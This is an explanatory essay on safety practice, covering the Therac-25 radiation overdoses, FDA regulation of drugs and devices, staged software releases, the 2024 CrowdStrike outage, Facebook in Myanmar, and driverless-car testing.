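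In July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, until the machine would no longer resume. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected one of the small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the system so that one broken switch could no longer cause the computer to register the wrong position. It told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000, but admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

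Canadian officials asked AECL to go further by making the machine end a treatment, rather than pause it, when the dose rate went wrong, and by adding an independent device to check the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, and did not install the device.

In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later said that he and his colleagues had believed AECL partly because it claimed to have made the machine 100,000 times safer. The earlier repair, which probably addressed the wrong fault, had made this accident harder to recognise.

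The machine in Tyler, Texas, then gave fatal overdoses to two men. After the first accident, on 21 March 1986, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital had the wiring checked, found nothing wrong and resumed treatment on 7 April. The second accident happened four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done.

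She had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The computer took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not detect changes to the prescription. One part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, and the software did not compare the two. Programmers call this kind of error a *race condition* because the result depends on the timing of separate processes. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the error.

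As an immediate fix, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan for correcting it, but hospitals kept treating patients with the machine while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of the plan.

In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April from complications of the overdose. The cause was a different programming error. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

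The FDA now concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian government asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the recommendation lasted until August. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL added hardware that included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

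### Why fixing each fault was not enough

AECL followed an iterate-and-fix approach with a radiation therapy machine that could give a patient a fatal dose in less than a second, and it learned very slowly. The machine's radiation sensors could not measure such a strong beam and gave low readings, so operators thought that patients had received too little radiation. Some operators were used to frequent errors, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Hospitals had little chance of learning from each other, because AECL told several of them that no similar accidents had happened. American hospitals did not have to report accidents until Congress changed the law in 1990. In 1989, the head of what is now the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions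 in hospitals.

The repairs were also too narrow. AECL changed the switch it suspected and disabled the key that had triggered the Tyler accidents, but another fault could still expose a patient to the strong beam. Leveson and Turner wrote, "There is always another software bug." An independent device that blocks the beam whenever the turntable is in the wrong place protects the patient from all such bugs, including undiscovered ones.

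A longer trial before sale might not have helped much. The hospital in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, so a trial of a few hundred patients would probably have found nothing. A better precaution would have been to assume that the software would sometimes fail and design the machine so that a software failure could not kill anyone. AECL did something close to this in a later hazard analysis. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same investigation, reports that the company assumed a rate of one in 10,000 hours for every kind of software failure, and criticizes this as like using one failure rate for every part of a car. But AECL did treat software as a possible cause of accidents, and when a consultant's inspection of the code left doubts about two functions, it fitted interlocks to back them up.

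### How the FDA controls devices

AECL brought the Therac-25 to market through *premarket notification*, a regulatory procedure in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. This saves manufacturers from proving again what is already known about a familiar design. However, a new machine can look much like an older one and do the same job, yet lack the safeguards that made the older one safe.

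Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. A flat piece of wood is a medical device if a company sells it for holding down a patient's tongue, but not if the company sells it for making ice lollies. Likewise, if a company used the same image-recognition program to sort photographs of cats and to look for tumours, the FDA would be concerned only with the second use, where a mistake may be fatal.

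The FDA puts medical devices into three classes of increasing risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Most Class II devices go through premarket notification. For a Class III device, such as a deep brain implant, the manufacturer normally needs *premarket approval*, based on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

For all but the simplest devices, manufacturers must also follow *design controls*, a set of steps for turning the intended use into a finished product and checking the result. Congress authorised the FDA to require them in 1990, and they took effect later that decade. A company designing a pump to deliver a painkiller, for example, first writes down what the pump must do, such as never giving more than a set dose in an hour. Its engineers then produce drawings and code, and test them against that requirement. They must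 also check that the requirement was right, for example by watching nurses use the pump under realistic conditions. These two checks are verification and validation, which have the same roles here as they do for airliners. The company must also review the design at planned stages, make sure the factory can build it correctly, and control later changes.

The company keeps the evidence in a *design history file*, which shows an inspector what the company decided, why, and who approved each decision. The file includes a hazard analysis, which the company must update as it discovers new dangers. Since February 2026 the FDA's rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485, under which the equivalent record is a "design and development file". AECL had few such records for the Therac-25, and told the FDA in 1986 that it had no single test plan or report for the software.

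Manufacturers must also watch for problems after sale, which is known as *post-market surveillance*. They have to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries, and hospitals have reporting duties too. If these rules had applied in 1985, the hospital in Marietta would have had to report its patient's burns once it suspected the machine. But a hospital that attributed the burns to a heating pad would have had no reason to report the machine, so surveillance still depends on somebody recognising the device as a possible cause.

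Leveson and Turner warned that overly strict standards can slow progress, and that a company may stop looking for dangers once it has met the standard. They also acknowledged that regulators have no simple rule for deciding when to forbid a device that is saving other patients' lives. Economists and doctors have tried to measure the harm caused by such caution most thoroughly for medicines.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

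The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. By then the drug had damaged the limbs and organs of roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died.

Few of the babies born with defects caused by thalidomide were American. A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to accept the evidence for thalidomide. She thought the application was incomplete and worried about reports of nerve damage in adults, though she did not know about the birth defects at first. The American manufacturer had nevertheless given the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, and some babies were born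 with defects as a result.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. The amendments also strengthened the reporting of side effects and required researchers to obtain consent from people in trials.

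The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. Kelsey had stopped it by carefully applying the older safety rule. The new requirement instead protected patients from relying on drugs that do nothing. It also made approval much more expensive, because researchers usually need large trials to show that a drug works.

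### Drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen by more than half after the law. He attributed the fall to the new requirements and concluded that patients had lost more from missing out on new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. The same year William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found a drug lag between the United States and Britain, with British patients generally getting new drugs sooner.

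Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Companies may already have made many of the easier discoveries. A simple count also gives a slightly altered sedative the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease. Wardell's comparison is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since companies in both countries could draw on the same science. But it treats earlier access as a benefit, which was not always true. In 1970, British doctors began prescribing practolol, a heart drug that the FDA never approved. Some patients suffered serious eye damage or scarring in the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from general use in the mid-1970s.

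These studies make a good case that the 1962 law delayed some useful medicines, but they do not settle whether it did more harm than good. That would require estimating both the lives lost to delay and the injuries prevented. The lives lost are harder to count, because doctors can often identify a patient whom a drug has hurt but rarely one who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. Approval times fell considerably after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers.

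### Choosing between two mistakes

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error, or false positive) or reject one that does (a Type II error, or false negative). In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how the balance between these errors should depend on the disease.

In a simple trial, researchers give the new drug to half the patients and a placebo or existing treatment to the rest. They divide the difference between the groups' average results by the variation they would expect from chance. If the result exceeds a critical value, they conclude that the drug works. The usual critical value of 1.96 gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Raising it keeps out more useless drugs but also more good ones. A larger trial can reduce both errors, but it takes longer and exposes more patients to whichever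 treatment turns out to be worse.

Let q be the probability that the drug works, α the chance of approving it if it is useless, and β the chance of rejecting it if it is good. If A and B are the harms done by these two mistakes, the expected harm is:

(1 − q) · α · A + q · β · B

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the drug is equally likely to work or not, and that the trial is large enough to detect a drug that works 80 percent of the time when α is 2.5 percent. With the trial size fixed, one can find the critical value that minimizes expected harm.

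| Relative harm of the two mistakes | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a good drug is 5 times as bad | 20% | 2% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| Approving a useless drug is 4.8 times as bad | 2.5% | 20% |
| Approving a useless drug is 10 times as bad | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, a regulator who insists on 2.5 percent acts as if approving a useless drug were almost five times as bad as rejecting a good one. That may be reasonable for a mild illness, where side effects could easily outweigh the benefits, but it is harder to defend when patients will soon die without treatment.

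Isakov and colleagues used American data on the burden of different diseases to estimate the two harms. For pancreatic cancer, they found that the best false-positive rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is too lax. An earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Their method chooses the size of the trial as well as the critical value, unlike the example above. It also counts the harm to patients inside the trial, and makes trials larger when more people will eventually depend on the result.

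The FDA has several programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious diseases. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the agency's published descriptions of these programmes about changing the statistical threshold to suit the severity of the disease.

Their percentages depend on uncertain assumptions, including the share of candidate drugs that work. That share could fall if the FDA relaxed its threshold, because easier approval might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. With the first row's error rates, about 17 percent of approved drugs would be useless if half of all candidates worked, and about 65 percent if only one in ten did. At the higher figure, doctors would struggle to tell which drugs to prescribe, and the best threshold would be stricter than the one originally calculated.

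The method is called Bayesian because it combines such prior probabilities with trial results. Although critics often complain that priors are subjective, the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats a prior as information from before the study, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), an article on a statistics blog. Earlier studies can provide that information, but they cannot determine how many useless treatments are worth accepting to get one good treatment approved. The case for varying the threshold by disease is still strong, because a single threshold also implies an answer to that question and applies it to every disease.

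### Approving changes in advance

Precaution also makes it harder for manufacturers to improve devices they already sell, because they normally have to make a new submission to the FDA for each significant change. This is a particular burden for makers of devices that use AI, who may want to retrain the software whenever they collect better data.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking separate authorisation for each one, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their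 effects.

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for bleeding and flags the ones radiologists should read first. The approved version of this hypothetical product finds 92 percent of bleeds.

- **Changes:** The company may retrain the software up to twice a year, so that it works with two more models of scanner. It may not extend the software to children or let it replace the radiologist, because either change would alter the intended use.
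- **Methods:** Radiologists label a set of test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must find at least 92 percent of bleeds overall and 90 percent on each model of scanner. The company then sends it to five hospitals for a month, and restores the old version if false alarms rise above an agreed limit.
- **Effects:** Training on the new scanners might make the software worse on the old ones. The company therefore tests every version on scans from both.

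If a new version finds only 89 percent of bleeds, the company cannot release it under the plan. To lower the limit, the company has to go back to the FDA.

The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023 and a first final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). It reissued the document in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that such guidance is not legally enforceable, so a company may propose a plan in a different form. The FDA must still accept the plan before the company can rely on it.

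This arrangement suits software that a company can test well and restore quickly. Its main weakness is that the company runs the tests itself and has a commercial reason to want the software to pass. Even an honest company can be misled by chance. If the test set in the example contained 400 bleeds, chance alone could move the measured detection rate by nearly three percentage points in either direction. A company that trained ten slightly different versions and released the highest-scoring one might therefore be choosing a version that scored well by luck. A careful plan would limit how often the company may use the same test scans and require it to record failed attempts as well as the successful one.

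## Web software and the CrowdStrike outage

A company can usually change its website without asking anyone's permission, and the harms it worries about are mostly lost orders, wasted time and outages. Under these conditions, companies developed the iterate-and-fix approach into a disciplined method with safeguards and limits on failure.

### Why web companies release first

When companies sold software on disks, a fault stayed on every customer's computer until the company mailed a replacement, so it made sense to test for months. A web company keeps the program on its own servers, so its engineers see most faults quickly and can restore the old version without users having to do anything.

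Frequent releases also make faults easier to trace. If a site slows down after a company releases six months of work at once, its engineers have thousands of changes to search through, whereas after a single change they know where to look. Gene Kim, whose early surveys with two colleagues grew into the Google research group DORA, recalls in the foreword to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that some companies released only once a year because each release took hundreds of error-prone manual steps. Amazon split its software into thousands of small services that teams could change separately, and by 2015 it was making 136,000 releases a day.

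Facebook turned the practice into a slogan, "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. In April 2014 he replaced the slogan with "move fast with stable infrastructure". Facebook had more than a billion users by then, but his reason was still speed. He said breaking things no longer made the company faster because engineers kept having to go back and fix bugs.

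### How a change reaches users

Suppose a programmer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. First, a computer runs thousands of *automated tests*, such as one checking that an order above a certain price ships free. The tests take minutes and catch many mistakes, but only in situations that somebody thought to test.

If the tests pass, the shop starts a staged release by sending 1 percent of its visitors to the new version. Engineers call this first group a *canary*, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. They compare it with a *control group* of the same size that uses the old version at the same time. Comparing the canary with yesterday's visitors would be less reliable, because a sale or a slow network could also change the results.

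The shop also has to wait for enough visitors in each group before it widens the release. If one page in 1,000 normally fails to load and the new version doubles that rate, the engineers would expect about 10 failures in the control group and 20 in the canary after 10,000 page views in each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. After 100,000 views in each group, they would expect about 100 and 200 failures, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

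Engineers monitor several measures at once, such as errors, loading times and completed orders, which makes false warnings more likely. If they watch 20 independent measures and treat any difference with a 5 percent chance of arising by luck as a warning, a good release has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one. They therefore usually set stricter thresholds for most measures and decide beforehand which ones can stop a release.

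If the canary seems to be working, the shop might widen the release to 10 percent of visitors, then half, then everyone. If not, an engineer or an automatic system rolls the change back. A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo everything the new one did. If the new code overcharged 300 customers, someone still has to refund them. If it overwrote their addresses, the shop needs a backup to recover them.

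After a serious failure, the team writes a review of what happened, why the tests and monitoring missed it, and who will make which repairs. Many companies avoid blaming individuals in these reviews so that engineers will admit what they did. The FAA had a similar reason for favouring counselling over fines, but a web team has more chances to learn because it can study dozens of minor failures a year.

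### Google's error budget

Someone still has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on keeping large services running, argues that past a certain point more reliability makes a service worse for its users. The extra reliability delays new features and raises costs, and users rarely notice it because their phones and mobile networks fail more often than the service does.

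Google's engineers therefore set a target for each service and treat the permitted failures as a budget. If a service must be available 99.9 percent of the time, the budget for 30 days is:

30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes

0.1% × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

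| Availability target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

An engineer alerted at night may need more than four minutes to get to her laptop, so the stricter targets require automatic rollback. Staged release also makes the allowed downtime last longer. A fault that blocks every visitor for half an hour uses 30 of the 43 minutes. If the company counts failures by the share of requests affected, the same fault uses only 18 seconds when it reaches 1 percent of visitors.

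The budget gives developers a reason to be careful, because a bad release today may delay the feature they want to launch next week. This works only if the engineers responsible for reliability can stop a launch. FAA specialists lacked that power when managers overruled them in favour of Boeing.

Unlike an aircraft maker with its one-in-a-billion limit, a web company can tell within a month whether it met a target of 99.9 percent availability. But the target doesn't account for how serious each failure is. A photo that loads on the second attempt and a photo the company has lost forever may both count as one failed request, so the company needs a separate, much stricter limit on data loss.

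### Speed and stability in the DORA surveys

DORA has spent more than a decade studying whether software teams that release quickly also have more failures. For its 2025 report, its researchers collected nearly 5,000 survey responses in June and July and drew on interviews with 78 software professionals. They measured *throughput* by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. They measured *instability* by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

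The researchers then sorted respondents into seven groups by their answers on these measures and others, such as burnout. Teams in the two best groups, which together made up about 40 percent of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. The survey is good evidence that many teams are both fast and stable, which counts against the common assumption that slower releases are automatically safer. But it does not show that a slow team would remain stable if it sped up. Another 15 percent of respondents were in a group that worked slowly and had stable systems, and some of them may have good reasons to be slow. Good automated tests or a product that is easy to maintain could make a team both fast and stable.

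The answers are also self-reported, and a team that monitors its service badly may report few failures because it does not notice them. People can also misjudge their own work. DORA cites an experiment by the research organisation METR in which developers using early-2025 AI tools worked 19 percent more slowly but believed the tools had made them 20 percent more efficient. DORA's researchers acknowledge part of the problem and describe most of their results as comparisons between people rather than proof of cause and effect.

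AI-assisted coding has made the question more pressing. In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent drop in throughput and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. In 2025, when 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, people who had adopted it more fully reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability.

DORA's researchers looked for evidence that AI offsets the harm of more failures by helping teams repair them quickly, and found none. Unstable releases were associated with worse products and more burnout however much people used AI. However, the researchers' measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output, so some of the extra instability might come from trusting AI too readily rather than from using it.

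Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". His explanation is plausible, but it implies that teams do give up stability for speed, at least for a while.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which offers a way to calculate financial returns rather than a new survey, tells companies to expect an early dip in productivity. Developers need time to check generated code, and the extra code piles up wherever testing or approval is slow. According to InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026), the calculation includes an "instability tax", which DORA illustrates by assuming that the share of failed changes rises from 5 to 6 percent. Even that small rise matters if AI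 also increases the number of changes. A team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would have 12 failures a month instead of 5.

More recently, the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, as reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. These figures are also self-reported, so the fall may partly reflect more accurate estimates rather than smaller savings.

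### What CrowdStrike sent out

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers that hospitals and airlines depended on. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

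CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer rather than one program. CrowdStrike tested each new version of Falcon extensively and put it through Microsoft's certification scheme. Between versions, it sent out small files describing new patterns of attack. It classed these files as data rather than code and did not release them in stages. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon received the files immediately.

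CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields to Falcon. The code that used these patterns supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every pattern had a *wildcard* in the last field, which accepted any value, so the program never had to read the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read that value from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

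CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern with 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in field 21, and a stress test using a pattern designed to match any value. It also ran each new file through a validator, but the validator compared the file with the written definition, which specified 21 fields, rather than with the code, which supplied 20. Earlier files had also worked on customers' computers. None of these checks used the missing 21st value, so together they provided no more evidence about it than any one of them alone. The Therac-20's years of use had been similarly misleading, because its hardware hid the errors in its software.

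Microsoft's certification could not have caught the problem either. The certification tests used the pattern files current when CrowdStrike certified a version of Falcon, and CrowdStrike wrote the faulty file months after introducing the new pattern type.

### Why the rollback failed

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which would have been reasonably fast for a website rollback. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS machines were not affected because they did not use this type of file.

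Most of the crashed computers could not download the correction. Falcon loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that does the same, so an affected computer would restart, read the faulty file and crash again. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that by 24 July the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was over 97 percent of its level in the week before the update, and by 29 July about 99 percent. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

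Safe iteration depends partly on faults being easy to see and quick to reverse. This fault was easy to see, but repair took days because the broken copies were on customers' machines rather than CrowdStrike's. Each failure also did much more harm than one on a typical website. A staged release could have compensated for both problems, since the crashes began almost at once and would have appeared in even a small first group.

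But the first group would have had to be very small. One percent of the affected machines is 85,000, and having to repair that many by hand would still have been a serious incident. A company that cannot undo a faulty update remotely should start with its own computers, where a crash inconveniences only its staff.

CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry. Attackers may already be using a new technique when the company sends out a pattern to detect it, so waiting leaves customers exposed. Delay harms patients in the same way when a regulator holds back a good drug. But a trial of an hour or two would have delayed the new protection only briefly, and CrowdStrike could have kept a faster route for emergencies.

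### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike reports that it corrected the number of values and also added safeguards against similar mistakes. A new check confirms that the two numbers match when engineers build the program, and new tests use a specific value in every field. The company also made the program check a list's length before reading from it, so that a similar mismatch in one of these files would no longer crash the computer.

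CrowdStrike now releases new files first to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each stage while engineers examine the results. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside security firms to review Falcon's code and started an independent review of its process from development to release.

Staged release is the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. But none of the changes CrowdStrike described that August would let a computer recover by itself if a bad file got through. Microsoft later added a Windows feature that can repair some machines that cannot start.

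### Facebook in Myanmar

CrowdStrike's failure was obvious immediately, but a company can take much longer to respond when its product causes harm while working as its engineers intended. Facebook's engineers could tell within minutes if pages were loading slowly or people were sharing fewer posts. But a false rumour that reached a million people would not have counted against an error budget, and it would have looked like a success on a measure of how much people shared.

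Few people in Myanmar had mobile phones until the government opened the market to foreign companies in 2013 and 2014. By 2018 the country had about 20 million Facebook users, and for many of them Facebook was practically the whole internet. In July 2014, less than three months after Zuckerberg promised stable infrastructure, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Researchers and local activists repeatedly warned the company about anti-Muslim hatred. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

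In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A year later, the United Nations' fact-finding mission reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, and called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. It wanted prosecutors to investigate senior generals for genocide. The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

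The mission's staff reported a Facebook post four times for targeting a human rights defender who had allegedly cooperated with them. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The company removed it several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact, but the mission later found at least 16 copies still circulating. Facebook's process could therefore miss a failure even when users reported it.

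The assessment that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, reached a similar conclusion in November 2018, finding that people were using Facebook to spread hatred and incite violence in Myanmar. When Facebook published the assessment, it agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this before 2018. BSR's agreement with the UN mission on this point makes the finding more convincing because Facebook had chosen and paid BSR.

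Neither investigation established how much of the violence Facebook caused. The army organised the campaign and could have carried it out without social media, and the UN mission said the effect of Facebook posts on violence still needed a thorough, independent examination. The evidence does show that Facebook received warnings of severe harm for years and had too few people to recognise it.

Staged release would not have solved this problem. No single new version caused it, and a trial among a few thousand users could not have shown what organised groups would do once much of the country was on Facebook. Under an iterate-and-fix approach, developers repair only the failures that someone has chosen to measure, and Facebook's fastest feedback measured whether the service worked and whether people used it. To notice this harm in time, Facebook would have had to define incitement to violence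 as a failure before entering the market and hire enough Burmese speakers to look for it.

Facebook began to do this in 2018. It banned the army's commander-in-chief in August and had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of the year. It also started publishing the percentage of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar that its own systems had found before any user reported it. That figure had risen from 13 percent in late 2017 to 63 percent. This was real progress in detection, but the percentage leaves out every post that Facebook never identified. If its systems found 63 hateful posts, users reported another 37 and 1,000 more went unnoticed, the figure would still be 63 percent.

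## Self-driving cars at Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

A company can update the software in a self-driving car almost as easily as it updates a website, but a mistake in that software can kill people. Three American companies handled this danger differently. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service one area at a time. Cruise, whose main owner was General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco and lost its permits after one serious crash. Tesla sold unfinished software to ordinary drivers and told them to keep watching the road.

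### What the companies had to show first

New cars can go on sale in the United States without federal approval. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. On 3 September 2026, for instance, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified the vehicle itself, and the agency began examining the basis for that certification the day service began.

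California required more of Waymo and Cruise. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. Before removing the driver, a company had to carry $5 million of insurance, keep a communication link to each car, tell police and firefighters how to deal with it, and certify that it had tested the car in the conditions where it would run. The California Public Utilities Commission decided whether the company could charge passengers. These rules were precautionary, but the evidence came mainly from the companies' own statements. California did not road-test the cars or set a maximum crash rate.

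Tesla needed none of these permits for its driver-assistance software, because a human driver remained responsible for the car. In Europe, Tesla had to get approval first. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the Dutch regulator gave the software provisional approval in April 2026, more than five years after the first American customers used it.

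### Waymo's stages and its safety case

In 2020, Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, which have wide streets and little rain. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It typically started with a safety driver, then carried its own employees without one, and then opened the service to the public. The service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

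This is a staged release by place as well as by number of users. It limits the damage from faults that appear on the first streets, but engineers can't learn there how the cars handle conditions those streets never have, such as heavy snow.

In 2023, Waymo published its method for building a safety case, which has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo says on its safety data page that it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests each new version of the software against them before using it without a driver. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving and the way the company runs the fleet.

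Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

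Waymo decides for itself whether a version meets its criteria. It has had an outside auditor check one part of the operation, the staff who remotely advise cars in confusing situations.

### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule for failure-free testing, which the aviation industry faces too, showing with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse would take:

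3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover enough miles to demonstrate their safety, if nobody died in that time. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

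Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A safety researcher objected on a specialists' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that no company would develop a car without taking many precautions that give some confidence beforehand. He and his colleagues asked how much the driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove even with that earlier confidence, and that the confidence people can have after safe driving depends heavily on how much they could justify before it.

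By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's number. But some of those cars had been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit him and fled. Waymo's software may not have been at fault in either crash, but the death rate for human driving also includes crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong.

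With two deaths, Waymo would need roughly 307 million more miles to pass RAND's test. At its reported pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take about a year and a half if nobody else died. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes rural highways and Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes in the areas where it operates.

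### Waymo's crash record

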